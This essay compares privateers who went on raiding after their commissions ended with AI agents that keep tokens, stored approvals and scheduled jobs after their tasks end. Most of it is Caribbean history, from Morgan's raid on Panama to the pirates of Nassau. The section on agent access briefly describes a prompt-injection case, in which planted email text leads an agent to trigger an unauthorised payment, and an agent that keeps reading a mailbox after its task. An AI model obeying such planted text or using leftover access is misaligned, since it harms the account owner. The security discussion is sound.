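# Privateers who kept raiding after their commissions ended, and AI agents that keep permissions after their tasks end

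## How a privateer's commission and an AI agent's permission are granted and ended

A privateer was a privately owned armed ship that a government had licensed to capture enemy ships in wartime. The word also meant the ship's captain. European governments relied on privateers from the late Middle Ages to the nineteenth century, partly because they were cheap, since private owners paid for the ships and the crews lived on shares of what they took. The licence was called a commission, or letter of marque. Some captains kept capturing ships after the commission had lapsed, the war had ended or the government behind it had fallen, and the authorities who caught them had to decide whether they were still lawful combatants or had become pirates.

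An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by calling software tools as well as writing text. To do a job, it usually needs permission to use somebody's email, files or servers, and that permission can outlast the job. Residual authority is permission or access that a person or program can still use after the reason for granting it has ended. The term applies to both the privateer captain and the agent, although what each has left at the end is quite different.

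### A privateering voyage

Jameson (1923), in *Privateering and Piracy in the Colonial Period*, defines a privateer as a private vessel or commander with a commission from a government at war to commit acts of warfare against that government's enemy. A pirate robs or commits violence at sea without authority from any organised government. The same attack on a merchant ship could therefore be a lawful act of war or a hanging offence, depending on the attacker's commission. Jameson adds that the legal distinction was hard to maintain in practice, because the captain was far from anyone who could supervise him and an unprofitable cruise gave him a motive to widen his range of targets.

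In the British system, the King empowered the Lord High Admiral to license privateers at the outbreak of a war, the Admiral empowered colonial governors, and the governors commissioned captains. The U.S. Congress declared war on Britain on 18 June 1812 and in the same act authorised the President to issue commissions. Eight days later it set out most of the procedure in one law, *An Act concerning Letters of Marque, Prizes, and Prize Goods*, which makes the American procedure easier to follow than the British one.

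A shipowner first filed a written application giving the ship's name, tonnage, armament, owners and crew size. The owners and the captain then signed a bond, promising to pay a fixed sum (five thousand dollars for most ships) if they broke its conditions. At least two people with no stake in the ship had to guarantee the bond. The signers agreed to obey American law, treaties and the President's instructions, to pay for any damage caused by violating them, and to hand the commission back if the President revoked it. When they signed the bond, the customs collector gave the captain his written instructions.

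President James Madison signed a short commission on 12 December 1814 for the *Prince Neufchatel*, a brig with eighteen guns and 129 men. Its text survives as *American Letter of Marque, 1812*. Madison authorised Captain Nicholas Millin to seize British vessels, public or private, on the high seas or in American or British waters, and to bring them into an American port so that a court could judge the capture.

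The President's instructions could narrow a commission considerably. In August 1812 Madison ordered privateers to leave alone American-owned ships that were bringing British goods home in response to news that Britain had repealed its trade restrictions. The privateer *Atas* received its commission that September with a copy of the order, and in October it seized one of these ships off the coast of Georgia. The captors argued that their commission gave them a general right of capture that the President could not limit while it was in force. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in *The Thomas Gibbons* (1814) and awarded them nothing. Justice Joseph Story wrote that the right of capture was "not an absolute vested right" but came entirely from the law and was subject to the President's lawful instructions.

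A captured ship or cargo was called a prize, and it did not yet belong to its captors. Congress forbade them to unload or sell anything until they had brought the prize into port and put it before a prize court. In the United States, this was the federal district court, which decided whether the capture was lawful and who owned the prize. The captors filed a claim, witnesses answered a standard list of questions, and the judge either condemned the prize, which made it the captors' property, or ordered its return. If the captors had acted without probable cause, he could also make the privateer's owners and commander pay damages.

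After a court condemned a prize, the marshal sold it at public auction. Congress's *An Act in addition to the act concerning letters of marque* of 1813 required the sale within sixty days. The proceeds were divided under an agreement the owners and crew had signed beforehand or, if they had none, half to the owners and half to the crew. Because this system didn't require wages, nobody aboard had an income from the ship once captures stopped.

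The court was as important to privateering as the commission. Unless the court condemned a captured ship, the captor had no good title to sell, and the former owner could reclaim the ship the next time it came into a friendly port.

### Four ways a commission could end

A privateer's commission and an AI agent's permission each have an issuer that grants them and a holder that uses them. The holder of a commission was often thousands of miles from the issuer, so a good deal depended on whether the holder received notice that it had ended.

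Issuers often limited a commission to a fixed period and wrote the end date in the document. This was the easiest kind of ending for a captain to know about, because he could check the date on board without word from home.

Privateering was lawful only between enemies, so peace ended the right to capture ships even if the issuer never cancelled the commission. The *Prince Neufchatel*'s letter of marque had no end date and ran "during the pleasure of the president", so a captain in mid-ocean could not have told from it whether the war was still on. On 3 July 1815, Madison commissioned the brig *Grand Turk* to capture Algerian ships, and a treaty ended the war with Algiers the same day. The brig never used the commission, but a captain who had sailed at once would have carried a new, genuine commission for a war that was already over.

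An issuer could also recall a commission while the war continued. Congress let the President revoke commissions "at pleasure" in 1812, and did so again in *An Act for the protection of the commerce of the United States*, the 1815 law against Algiers. Both laws tied the bond to the return of the physical document. This was useful because a stranger shown a revoked commission at sea could not tell it from a valid one. The 1812 law also required privateers to show their papers to American warships and consuls, which gave officials some chance of finding a revoked commission. It had no rule for a captain who took a prize before he heard of the recall.

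The deepest disagreement was over what happened to a commission when its issuer fell from power. After James II lost the English throne in 1688, he continued to commission privateers from exile in France. The Privy Council asked a group of lawyers whether English subjects caught using those commissions could be treated as pirates. Matthew Tindal, one of those who answered yes, argued in *An essay concerning the laws of nations, and the rights of soveraigns* (1694) that other nations recognise a king's commissions only because he has the power to make war, peace and contracts for his people. Tindal reasoned that a king who loses this power also loses the privilege of having his commissions recognised, much as a legal representative can no longer act for a client who has withdrawn his authority.

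I think most readers would find Tindal's practical points stronger than his theory, because they concern what happens to the victims. A deposed king had no court to judge captures, so his privateers would decide for themselves whether a capture was lawful. He also had no way to return a ship that his men had wrongly taken, and no trade or territory that an injured nation could threaten to make him stop.

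The lawyers on the other side replied that a pirate is an enemy of all mankind, so men who attacked only one nation's ships were not pirates. Tindal also addressed the objection that a king unjustly deposed by his subjects keeps his right to the kingdom, and with it the means of recovering it. His account of his opponents is hostile, but he conceded, awkwardly for his own case, that William III's government had treated James's followers in Ireland as enemies, not robbers, for as long as they had an army in the field and held fortified towns. By that test, an issuer of commissions loses his power gradually, and a captain at sea has to guess how much of it remains.

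Eight of James's privateers stood trial in 1694. Their advocate, William Oldish, argued that allegiance to a sovereign was a choice, not an obligation. *Prosecuting privateers for piracy* (Craze, 2016) argues that his position helped to turn piracy in English law from a form of treason into a crime against property. Parliament also passed a statute against such commissions, which the American Congress copied in 1790, as Justice Bushrod Washington explained in the Pennsylvania Circuit Court's *United States v. Jones* (1813). Under the 1790 law, an American who attacked other Americans at sea was a pirate even if he carried a foreign commission. The Library of Congress (2020) describes how this exposed Confederate privateers to the death penalty in the Civil War, although some jurists objected. The Union put captured crews on trial, but backed down when the Confederacy threatened to execute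 Union prisoners in return. Tindal had dismissed the threat of retaliation as an argument that any robber could use, but it was more effective for privateers backed by an army.

### How an AI agent gets access

Suppose a small business owner asks an AI agent to find last year's invoices in the company mailbox and summarise them for the accountant.

The agent works through tools, which are functions such as "search mail", "read message" and "send message". The model writes a request to use a tool, the program around the model carries it out and returns the result, and the model then picks the next step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 such tools created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a rising share that act on the world instead of only looking things up.

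The owner signs in to the mail service and approves the connection. The service then issues an access token, a string of characters that it accepts as proof that the bearer may act. The agent's software stores the string and sends it with each request. With the simplest kinds of token, the service cannot distinguish the intended agent from anyone else who has the string.

Each token has a scope, the set of actions it permits, such as "read mail" or "send mail". Surapani and colleagues point out that ordinary scopes leave out the purpose of the task, the permitted recipients and any rule that access should stop when the task is complete. So when the owner agreed to a summary of last year's invoices, the service recorded only that the software may read mail.

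An access token ends when it expires at a time fixed in advance, or when the issuer revokes it before then. Many services also issue a second, longer-lived token that the software can exchange for new access tokens, so the software may keep its access for months even if each access token expires after an hour. Some services check only a token's signature and expiry time, without consulting the issuer, so they keep accepting a revoked token until it expires.

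The agent's own software holds two other kinds of permission, stored approvals and scheduled tasks. Many agents ask the user to confirm a risky step, such as sending a message, before taking it. A stored approval is a "yes" that the agent saves and applies to later actions without asking again. A scheduled task is a job that the software starts at set times without a new request. If the owner asks for a check every Monday until the accounts are filed, the schedule may well include the weekly check but not the condition for ending it.

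There are decent reasons to let permissions last. An agent that asks about everything trains people to click "yes" without reading, and Surapani and colleagues warn that this fatigue leads people to grant broad "remember my approval" permissions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, would give agents standing permissions for routine work that is easy to undo. In high-stakes fields such as health care, it would grant access only when the agent needs it and only for as long as the task lasts, and it would cancel active tokens automatically if the agent began to behave suspiciously. Mailbox access doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the proposal classes drafting an email as reversible and sending one to an outsider as irreversible, and one token often covers both. These are designs based on security principles, not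 measurements of how much access agents keep.

The accountant files the accounts and the job is over. The token, the stored approval and the Monday check are separate records, perhaps kept in different places, and cancelling one does not cancel the others.

Most of the ways a commission could end have a fairly close counterpart in an AI agent's permission. A token's expiry corresponds to the end date written in a commission, and its revocation corresponds to the commission's recall. The fall of the issuer resembles the departure of the employee who connected the mailbox, or the closure of the company that ran the agent. The end of the war corresponds to the completion of the task, but peace ended a privateer's right to capture without anyone cancelling his commission, while finishing a task has no effect on a token unless somebody has built software to revoke it at that point. Surapani and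 colleagues use the term "authorization decay" for authority that was valid when granted and has since become stale or excessive, and one of their examples is a token that has not yet expired although the task is complete.

### Lapsed right and remaining power

When a commission ended, the captain lost his legal right to take prizes but kept his ship, guns and crew. He could still capture a merchant ship, but an honest prize court would no longer grant him title to it, so he needed a corrupt governor or a buyer who would not ask how he got it.

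An agent has no equivalent of a privateer's guns, and its only power over the mailbox comes from the mail service accepting its token. The service keeps accepting the token until it expires or someone revokes it. The agent therefore keeps both its formal permission and its power after the task that justified them has ended. The nearest equivalent at sea would be a prize court that kept condemning ships after a war because nobody had told the judge it was over.

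This makes leftover access harder to notice, since each request looks normal to the service that receives it, but easier to stop. An admiralty couldn't disarm a ship by letter, and a captain could ignore a recall. An agent's access can be revoked without its cooperation, even if the agent is never notified. Once the service has been notified and refuses the token, the agent can no longer use that token to reach the mailbox.

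A holder can exceed a grant in time, by using it after it ends, or in scope, by using it for things it never covered. Excess in scope can happen while the grant is still in force.

*United States v. Jones* concerned only the scope of a commission. John Jones was first lieutenant of the American privateer *Revenge*, which had been commissioned for three weeks when it stopped a neutral Portuguese brig in November 1812. According to the brig's officers, Jones put a pistol to the captain's chest, took several hundred dollars and directed a general plunder while the *Revenge* flew English colours. Defence witnesses swore that he had behaved politely, returned to his ship and fallen asleep on deck, and that another man who looked like him had robbed the brig. His lawyers also argued that nobody acting under a commission could commit piracy. Justice Washington told the jury that this was wrong.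 He said that a commissioned captain who seized a neutral ship as a prize had committed a trespass and had to return the ship, and also had to pay damages unless he had probable cause. If the captain meant to rob the ship, with no intention of going to court, he was a pirate despite his commission.

Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that exceeds its permission in a similar way. A user authorises it to summarise the invoices in an inbox, but an attacker has planted text in one message that calls for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without passing on the read-only restriction. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. All of this could happen within minutes of the original grant, so making the permission expire sooner would not have helped.

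An agent can stay within its scope but keep working after its task has ended, as when it opens the same mailbox every Monday after the accounts are filed and reads only invoices. An expiry date would have stopped it. Real incidents can involve both acting too late and exceeding the permitted scope, as when a captain robs a neutral ship after the peace, or a program uses a forgotten token to delete files unrelated to its original job. A narrower scope would not have ended the program's access, but it would have limited what anyone could do with the token.

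## Jamaica, 1670 to 1682: raids on Spain after the peace treaty

English forces took Jamaica from Spain in 1655, and its harbour at Port Royal became a base for privateers who attacked Spanish ships and towns. In July 1670 England and Spain signed a treaty to end the attacks. Six months later Henry Morgan, who had a commission from the governor of Jamaica, sacked the city of Panama. Captains from the island were still raiding Spanish ports ten years after the treaty, by then with foreign commissions, passes to cut wood or no papers.

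### The commission, the treaty and the order to stop

Sir Thomas Modyford, the governor who commissioned Morgan, had favoured attacks on Spanish America for years. *The Life of Sir Henry Morgan* (Cruikshank, 1935) says that in the 1650s, when Modyford lived in Barbados, he proposed an easy conquest of Spanish provinces to Oliver Cromwell. As governor he also lacked the means to restrain the privateers. In 1667 he told Lord Arlington, the Secretary of State in London, that he would gladly have kept them off the Spanish, but "I had no money to pay them nor frigates to force them".

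London's policy wavered. In 1668 Morgan sacked the Spanish port of Portobello, though his commission allowed him to attack only ships. When Spain protested, the English council replied that the two countries' peace treaty of 1667 did not extend to the Americas. A year later Modyford called in all his commissions, apparently on orders from England, and proclaimed peace. By then Spain's queen regent had told her American governors to make open war on the English. In June 1670 Manuel Rivero Pardal, a Portuguese captain in Spanish service, landed on Jamaica's north coast, burned some houses and carried off prisoners. He also nailed a canvas to a tree, challenging Morgan to come out and fight him.

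On 29 June the Council of Jamaica ordered a commission for Morgan as commander of all the island's ships of war. It cited the queen's order and a clause in Modyford's instructions that it took to cover a "great and urgent necessity" (minutes summarised in British History Online, *America and West Indies*). *The Buccaneers in the West Indies in the XVII Century* (Haring, 1910) dates the commission itself to 2 July. It allowed Morgan to seize enemy ships, and to land and attack Santiago de Cuba or any other place where the Spanish kept stores for the war or gathered their forces.

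Sir William Godolphin, the English ambassador, concluded the Treaty of Madrid six days after the commission was issued, on 8 July by the English calendar and 18 July by the Spanish. Spain recognised England's existing American colonies, and both sides agreed to restrain raiding. Because news travelled slowly, the treaty gave the Caribbean governors eight months from ratification to publish it, and they were to do so simultaneously. Even if both crowns had ratified it on the day of signing, the governors would have had until March 1671.

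On 12 June Arlington had already written to Modyford that talks with Spain were under way. Until the talks produced an answer, Modyford was to keep the privateers as they were when the letter arrived, but he had to make them "forbear all hostilities at land". The letter reached Jamaica in mid-August, a day after Morgan had left harbour with eleven ships and 600 men. Modyford called him back, showed him the order and told him to behave "with all moderation possible in carrying on the war". Morgan answered that he would have to land for wood, water and food, but that he would leave Spanish towns alone unless he was sure they were preparing to attack Jamaica.

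These exceptions left little of the order in force. In September Morgan sent his vice-admiral, Edward Collier, with six ships and 400 men to the South American coast, where Collier sacked Rio de la Hacha and held it to ransom for salt, maize and meat. In October three captains sailed into Port Royal after plundering Granada, in Nicaragua, without a commission. Modyford reproved them and ordered them to join Morgan.

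### Panama

By December Morgan had 36 ships and 1,800 men, several hundred of them French. On the 2nd his captains met at the western end of Hispaniola and agreed unanimously to take Panama, on the grounds that its president had granted commissions against the English. Morgan's own commission did not name Panama, but the captains could argue that the phrase "any other place" covered it.

Morgan's men stormed the fort at the mouth of the Chagres river at the end of December, and on 9 January 1671 he started inland with 1,400 men. On the tenth day they beat the president's militia outside Panama. Most of the city burned down that night, probably because the president had ordered his own people to set fire to it. The raiders stayed for four weeks. Alexandre Exquemelin, who took part, later published an account describing how they tortured prisoners to find hidden valuables. Haring thinks his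 story of the sack is mostly true. The fleet's surgeon, Richard Browne, put the plunder at more than £70,000. The ordinary men got about £10 each and accused Morgan and the other commanders of cheating them.

Modyford had commissioned Morgan, but the crown revoked Modyford's own commission as governor five days before Morgan started up the river. By the time the raiders reached Panama, England had also made peace with Spain, and the king had forbidden attacks on land. Jamaica had received official word only of the ban on land attacks.

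### What Modyford and Morgan knew

There is a fairly good case that they did not know about the peace. In May 1671, after Morgan's return, a messenger from Spanish Santo Domingo brought a copy of the treaty to Port Royal and proposed that the two sides fix a date for publishing it. Modyford still had no official word of it from London, and Haring thinks he could justly have complained of neglect. On 31 May the Council of Jamaica formally thanked Morgan for carrying out his commission, so its members either saw no conflict with the treaty or did not care about one.

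Modyford argued that the raid had prevented a Spanish invasion. The queen's order and Pardal's landing gave him some reason to fear one, and Haring accepts that the fear was sincere. But he also thinks Morgan's men had added to it by deliberately taking prisoners and forcing them to confess that some Spanish port was fitting out a fleet. Morgan had promised to spare Spanish towns unless they were preparing an attack, so the forced confessions released him from his promise.

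The Spanish believed the English had deliberately rushed the raid. After news of it reached Madrid, a report from London circulated there that the English government had privately encouraged the raid, and that Godolphin had negotiated a long delay before the treaty's publication to leave time for it. Haring calls this false. The evidence against Modyford is stronger. Arlington had written to him that a settlement might be near and that the king wanted no more attacks on land. Morgan's captains sent a boat to tell Modyford they had decided to attack Panama, and when he wrote to Morgan ten days after the boat arrived, he did not forbid the attack. The fleet had sailed by then, so a countermand might not have reached it.

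The two men probably didn't know the treaty had been signed, but both knew the crown wanted the land raids to stop. News of the peace would have removed their excuse, but not knowing about it probably didn't cause the raid, since they had already found ways around an order against attacking places like Panama.

Arlington's wording had made that easier. The state papers include a draft, in his own hand, of a letter from the king requiring Modyford to prevent "absolutely and forthwith" any landing to invade or plunder Spanish territory. The letter of 12 June was much softer. A governor whose fleet had just sailed could read its instruction to "keep them as they are" as permission to let the fleet continue, and Arlington had not forbidden captures at sea.

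### Arrests, and a knighthood

Sir Thomas Lynch, the new governor, landed on 25 June 1671 with orders to arrest Modyford. Afraid of Modyford's friends, he waited seven weeks before inviting Modyford aboard a frigate, where he produced the order and assured him that his life and fortune were safe. Panama was probably not the original reason for the arrest. Godolphin reported the raid from Madrid only on 2 June, too late to affect the orders Lynch carried from England, and Haring suspects that Charles II had promised Spain the governor's removal in 1670. Modyford went to the Tower of London in November. Morgan, who had been ill, followed him to England as a prisoner in April 1672.

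The king then forgave them both. He knighted Morgan and appointed him lieutenant-governor. Morgan returned to Jamaica in March 1675, apparently on the same ship as Modyford. Later, while acting as governor, he also served as judge of the island's Admiralty court. According to Cruikshank, Morgan admitted that he had left school too young to know much law and was "more used to the pike than the book".

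Lynch had meanwhile published the peace, revoked Modyford's commissions against Spain and offered a pardon to privateers who submitted. Two captains who held those commissions, an Englishman named Thurston and a man known as Diego, ignored the offer and kept taking Spanish ships, which they carried to the French island of Tortuga. Another captain, Johnson, fled Port Royal when Lynch proclaimed the peace, seized a Spanish ship and killed its captain and a dozen or more of the crew. A hurricane drove him back to Jamaica, where Lynch assigned his trial to Modyford's son, who told the jury that they could not convict him. Johnson was acquitted, and half an hour after the court rose he was drinking with his judges. Lynch presided over a second trial and had him hanged. The king reprimanded Lynch for retrying him, which was contrary to English law.

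### Why governors kept issuing commissions

The king could renounce raids on Spain, but many of the benefits went to people in the colonies. Privateers defended islands that had almost no warships. They spent their money in Port Royal's taverns, and local people invested in fitting out their ships. The government was entitled to a tenth and a fifteenth of condemned prizes, and a governor could charge for the commission. Modyford reported receiving only £20 for the one used at Portobello, a raid he said brought each man £60, but he had good reason to understate his share.

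People outside Jamaica bore much of the harm from the raids. After the raid on Panama, Godolphin needed all his tact to stop Spain from seizing the goods of English merchants in Spain, who had nothing to do with Jamaica. The colonists did not escape entirely, because the Spanish also took revenge on English ships in the Caribbean. But a governor who needed armed men right away could easily discount a reprisal that might come the next year.

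A captain whom one governor refused could also apply to another. Lynch's cancellation of Jamaican commissions had no effect on French ones, and France was at war with Spain for much of the 1670s. English captains who rejected the pardon took commissions from the French governor of Tortuga and western Hispaniola and sold their prizes in his ports. Lord Vaughan, who became governor of Jamaica in 1675, accused Morgan, his deputy, of steering English crews towards these commissions, and Morgan's brother-in-law of collecting the French governor's one-tenth share of prizes brought into Jamaica. Morgan denied it and called the letters produced against him forgeries. His secretary admitted that such letters existed but said Morgan had never sent them, and the government in London left Morgan in office.

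In April 1677 Jamaica's assembly made it a felony for an Englishman of the island to serve a foreign prince without the governor's licence, and a pardon followed in July. By August about 300 men had come in. Vaughan had also refused to treat a French commission as a defence in the case of James Browne, a Scot whose commission came from Governor d'Ogeron of Tortuga, who had died in 1675. Early in 1677 Browne took a Dutch slave ship, killed its captain and landed about 150 captives in Jamaica. Vaughan had him convicted of piracy. The assembly twice asked for a reprieve, but an order meant to save Browne arrived half an hour after he was hanged.

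The French governors had less control over their own commissions. They relied on the privateers to defend the colony, so even when they withdrew a commission, they did not dare to punish a captain who kept using it. According to Haring, captains altered three-month permissions to read three years and passed the papers from hand to hand long after the reason for issuing them had gone. He describes this as a general habit and names no captain who changed a date, but he reports that in 1680 the Sieur de Grammont raided La Guaira, the port of Caracas, under a commission that predated the peace between France and Spain.

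Some holders also claimed more than their commissions allowed. William Dampier, an English sailor who went to the Pacific with Bartholomew Sharp, wrote that the governor at Petit Goave in Hispaniola sent captains to sea with blank commissions to hand out as they saw fit. He had heard that in peacetime these commissions gave only a liberty "to Fish, Fowl and Hunt", and that the holders used them as a pretext to plunder anywhere in America. In the 1680s Lynch asked London to find out from the French ambassador whether the French governors had authority to grant commissions of war, so that his frigates could tell privateers from pirates.

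### Coxon and Sharp

John Coxon's career shows how much a captain could gain by moving between governors. In 1677 he helped capture Santa Marta, on the South American coast, with an English and French force that flew French colours. He then brought about a hundred Englishmen into Port Royal to claim the benefit of the new law, and handed over the captured bishop of Santa Marta.

Two years later he was raiding again, this time with Sharp. In the autumn of 1679 their group plundered Spanish storehouses in the Gulf of Honduras and took some 500 chests of indigo. Most of them offered to pay customs duty if the governor of Jamaica let them land the cargo at Port Royal, and said they would otherwise take it to Rhode Island or a Dutch colony. The governor, now the Earl of Carlisle, let them in even though he had taken security from some of these captains for their good behaviour, and they divided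 the indigo openly. He sent a frigate to search the coast for the ones who had not paid. When the Spanish ambassador complained, Carlisle answered that the indigo had come "in lawful ships by lawful men".

In December Coxon, Sharp and four other captains met at the eastern end of Jamaica, and in January 1680 they sailed for Portobello. They said later that Carlisle had given them permission to cut logwood, a tree used for dye that grew on coasts claimed by Spain. Haring thinks this very likely. If so, Carlisle gave this permission about nine months after the king told him in a letter to discourage logwood cutting, and just after the same men had returned from Honduras with a cargo of stolen indigo. Haring concludes that Carlisle was grossly negligent but did not deliberately support the raiders.

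A logwood pass gave no right to capture anything, and by this time neither England nor France was at war with Spain. More than 300 men landed some way from Portobello, marched along the coast for four days and entered the town on 17 February. They left with their plunder just before 700 Spanish soldiers arrived from Panama, and each man received 100 pieces of eight, which were Spanish silver coins. In April 334 men crossed the isthmus on foot to raid the Pacific coast. When the governor of Panama asked to see their commission, Captain Richard Sawkins promised to "bring our Commissions on the muzzles of our Guns".

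Carlisle issued a warrant for the captains in May 1680 and then left for England. On the way he met Coxon, who had quarrelled with the others and come back across the isthmus. Carlisle chased him for a day but didn't catch him. Morgan, now acting governor, issued his own warrant in July and banned all dealings with the crews. He appears to have meant it, although nearly the whole council was on Coxon's side. Its members joined in offering £2,000 as security that Coxon, if Morgan let him return, would never again take a commission from anyone but the King of England.

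Sharp stayed in the Pacific for eighteen months, burning and plundering Spanish towns from Ecuador to Chile, then sailed around Cape Horn and reached the eastern Caribbean in January 1682. The ports were less welcoming than in 1679. An English frigate was at Barbados, and the governor of Antigua refused to let the ship in, so the company split up. Sharp and sixteen others found passage to England from Nevis. The Spanish ambassador had several of them arrested, and they were tried for piracy committed in the Pacific. The court did not convict them, which Haring attributes to defective evidence, so the verdict is not evidence that they had valid papers. Four men from the same voyage went to Jamaica, where a court condemned them. One of the four had surrendered and testified against the rest. The judges recommended two for mercy and the last, "a bloody and notorious villein", for execution.

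By 1682 Coxon had a new commission against the Spanish from Robert Clarke, whom the private proprietors of the Bahamas had appointed governor. Clarke was in a dispute with the Spanish over the wreck of a silver ship and had commissioned several captains, although the Treaty of Madrid had left him no right to do so. Coxon took his commission to Jamaica and showed it to Lynch, who was governor there again. Lynch wrote Clarke an angry letter and sent the commission to London.

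There, on 24 August, the government committee in charge of the colonies read "Governor Robert Clarke's commission to the pirate Coxon", according to its journal in British History Online's *America and West Indies*. The committee ordered the proprietors to appear within a week to answer for Clarke. The proprietors had already told his successor to arrest him and recall every commission against the Spanish. A letter to Lynch, also in British History Online, reports that they had summoned Clarke home in custody.

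Coxon remained free, and in October 1682, two months after the committee had called him a pirate, Lynch sent him with three ships to bring the English logwood cutters home from Honduras. His crew tried to seize the ship and go privateering. Coxon killed one or two of them, forced eleven overboard and brought three back to Port Royal for trial. A year later he had gone back to piracy.

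## Nassau after 1713: privateers who became pirates

The Peace of Utrecht in 1713 ended eleven years of war between Britain and its enemies France and Spain, and British privateers lost the right to capture French and Spanish ships. By 1717 hundreds of pirates were based at Nassau, a harbour on the island of New Providence in the Bahamas. Neither Henry Jennings nor Benjamin Hornigold, two captains who helped to make Nassau a pirate port, fits neatly into the usual explanation in popular histories, which is that these pirates were seamen who turned to piracy after they lost their living in the peace.

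### What the peace left in place

When the war ended, privateer owners tied up their ships and put the crews ashore, according to Colin Woodard's *The Republic of Pirates*, quoted in Far Outliers' *European Peace Dividends, 1713* (2016). The crews knew how to chase and board merchant ships, and in the Bahamas they had a harbour where hardly anyone would try to arrest them. French and Spanish forces had sacked the islands four times between 1703 and 1706, and the colony's proprietors had more or less abandoned it. In 1714 the lieutenant governor of Bermuda reported about 200 families living there without any government.

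Nassau had no prize court, but captains could still sell stolen goods there. In *Pirates, Merchants, and Imperial Authority in the British Atlantic, 1716-1726*, Wilson (2017) found accounts of traders from Bermuda, Boston, Rhode Island, Virginia and the Carolinas who sailed there to exchange supplies for cheap plunder. The traders had good reason to hide these trips, so the size of the trade is unknown.

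Captures at sea also continued after the peace. Spain barred nearly all foreigners from trading with its American colonies, and its governors commissioned private ships as coastguards to enforce the ban. Many of the ships' captains went well beyond their commissions. They treated a single Spanish coin on board as proof of smuggling, although Spanish coins were the ordinary money of the British colonies. In 1714 they took at least ten ships from Jamaica. Jamaica's merchants called the captains pirates and asked their own governor for protection.

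### Jennings and the salvage camp

In July 1715 a hurricane wrecked most of a Spanish treasure fleet off Florida and killed more than a thousand people. The survivors, with help from Havana, began to recover the silver and store it in a camp on the beach.

That November and December, Lord Archibald Hamilton, the governor of Jamaica, commissioned ten privateers to attack pirates. Britain was at peace with Spain, so his instructions forbade them to attack anyone else. Jennings, in the *Bersheba*, and John Wills, in the *Eagle*, received their commissions on 21 November. The commissions were to last six months, according to a deposition in British History Online by Samuel Page, a Jamaican official who was working to have Hamilton removed.

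Both captains went straight to Florida. According to a Spanish envoy's letter in the same state papers, they anchored near the camp under Spanish colours, landed their men at night and marched on it in the morning. The Spanish commander asked if it was war. They said no, they had come to fish for the wrecks. He told them the silver belonged to the King of Spain and offered 25,000 pieces of eight, but they took about 120,000, along with four of the camp's cannon. John Balchen, who commanded a British warship at Jamaica, called the raid "the greatest of piracy" and added that those who got a share of the money thought it just.

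Jennings could not use a lapsed commission or late news of the peace as an excuse. His commission was at most two months old, and it never covered Spanish property.

Hamilton's part in the raid is harder to judge. He had invested in both ships and knew they were going to the wrecks, and he believed that anyone could salvage a wreck the Spanish were not already working. Another captain, Jonathan Barnet, testified that Hamilton had told him to take what money he could if he was stronger than the Spaniards, but Barnet's ship belonged to Hamilton's political enemies on the island. Wilson clears Hamilton of ordering the raid, partly because Hamilton refused his share of the silver when he heard that it came from the shore. The refusal is decent evidence of what he thought in January, but weaker evidence of what he expected in November, when he let the armed ships sail for a beach where there was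 a large amount of silver.

The raid prompted Jamaicans to fit out at least twenty more sloops for the wrecks, and Balchen lost ten sailors in two days, "all mad to go a wrecking". The Spanish envoy asked Hamilton to recall the ships by proclamation. Hamilton replied in February 1716 that a recall might keep the men from coming home and push them into "desperate attempts", since they would expect to be tried and to lose their plunder. But he issued one on 24 April, and the next day he banned British subjects from diving on the wrecks. London replaced him in May, after his enemies sent agents there to accuse him of sponsoring the raids. He was shipped home under arrest, but the case against him collapsed.

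In Wilson's account, Hamilton was right about the recall, which cut off perhaps five or six hundred men from Jamaica and other established ports. These men gathered in the Bahamas and became pirates. This is plausible for most of them, but Jennings had not waited for the recall. John Vickers, who had left New Providence for Virginia, swore in a deposition, also in British History Online, that Jennings reached New Providence around 22 April with a French ship of 32 guns. Britain was also at peace with France, and Hamilton did not issue his proclamation until two days later. Jennings did not take the ship to a prize court. A few days after the crew reached New Providence, they were "caballing" over how to share out the French goods, according to Allen Bernard's deposition in *A Story of Henry Jennings, Part Two* (2014).

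Another of Hamilton's captains, Francisco Fernandez, tried to stay partly within the law. He captured a Spanish sloop loaded with silver, which the Spanish had earlier taken from a Jamaican owner. He removed the silver and waited at sea with it after sending the sloop to Jamaica for condemnation, which the court granted. Vickers reported that Fernandez had gone to the north side of Jamaica to find out if he could safely go home, and meant to settle among the pirates if he couldn't.

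### Hornigold and the English ships

Hornigold had started earlier and with fewer resources. In April 1714 the lieutenant governor of Bermuda named him as a leader among three crews who were raiding the Spanish from the Bahamas in open boats, each carrying about 25 men. The lieutenant governor estimated that they had taken £60,000 in eight months, while the *Boston News-Letter* reported 52,700 pieces of eight, which would have been worth roughly £12,000. Wilson infers from their choice of victims that these men had probably served on British privateers during the war, but he cites no commission for Hornigold.

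Hornigold did treat the English leniently for a time. When he stopped one English captain's ship, his pirates took little except the crew's hats, explaining that they had got drunk the night before and thrown their own overboard. In 1716 the *Boston News-Letter* reported that a group of pirates said "they never consented to the Articles of Peace with the French and Spaniards". By that reasoning, they were still at war, and only the French and Spanish were legitimate targets.

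Vickers's deposition makes it hard to believe that Hornigold considered himself a lawful privateer. According to the deposition, he arrived at New Providence in November 1715 in the *Mary*, a Jamaican sloop he had taken from its British owner, and sent it back once he had captured and fitted out a Spanish sloop. Thomas Walker, a former judge, had arrested a man for robbing a Spanish boat, but the prisoner went free when Hornigold arrived, and Hornigold declared that all pirates were under his protection. Jennings, meanwhile, took a captured Spanish sloop from Hornigold. Hamilton had commissioned Jennings to attack pirates, so this may have been the only capture Jennings made that his commission covered.

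According to the usual story, Hornigold's crew turned against him in 1716 because he would not let them plunder English ships, and most of them chose Samuel Bellamy as captain instead. The timing is at least consistent with the testimony of John Brett, a sailor who said in Boston in 1717 that Bellamy was already commanding a sloop when he captured Brett in June 1716. Brett's testimony is in Jameson's collection of trial records, available on Project Gutenberg.

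Thomas Barrow, who called himself governor of New Providence, said his followers would leave the English alone unless attacked, but they then robbed a New England ship in the harbour and beat the master of a Bermuda sloop. By the summer of 1717 the pirates were attacking British ships from the Carolinas to Newfoundland. Wilson attributes this mainly to the growing difficulty of recovering silver from the wrecks, because the Spanish guarded the shore and the remaining silver lay in deeper water. Crews who still wanted to get rich needed bigger ships and more guns, which they could take from British merchants.

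### The pardon of 1717

Merchants in Bristol, who traded heavily with the Caribbean, petitioned George I for protection in May 1717. His advisers on colonial trade recommended sending warships, offering a pardon and fortifying New Providence. The king proclaimed the pardon on 5 September.

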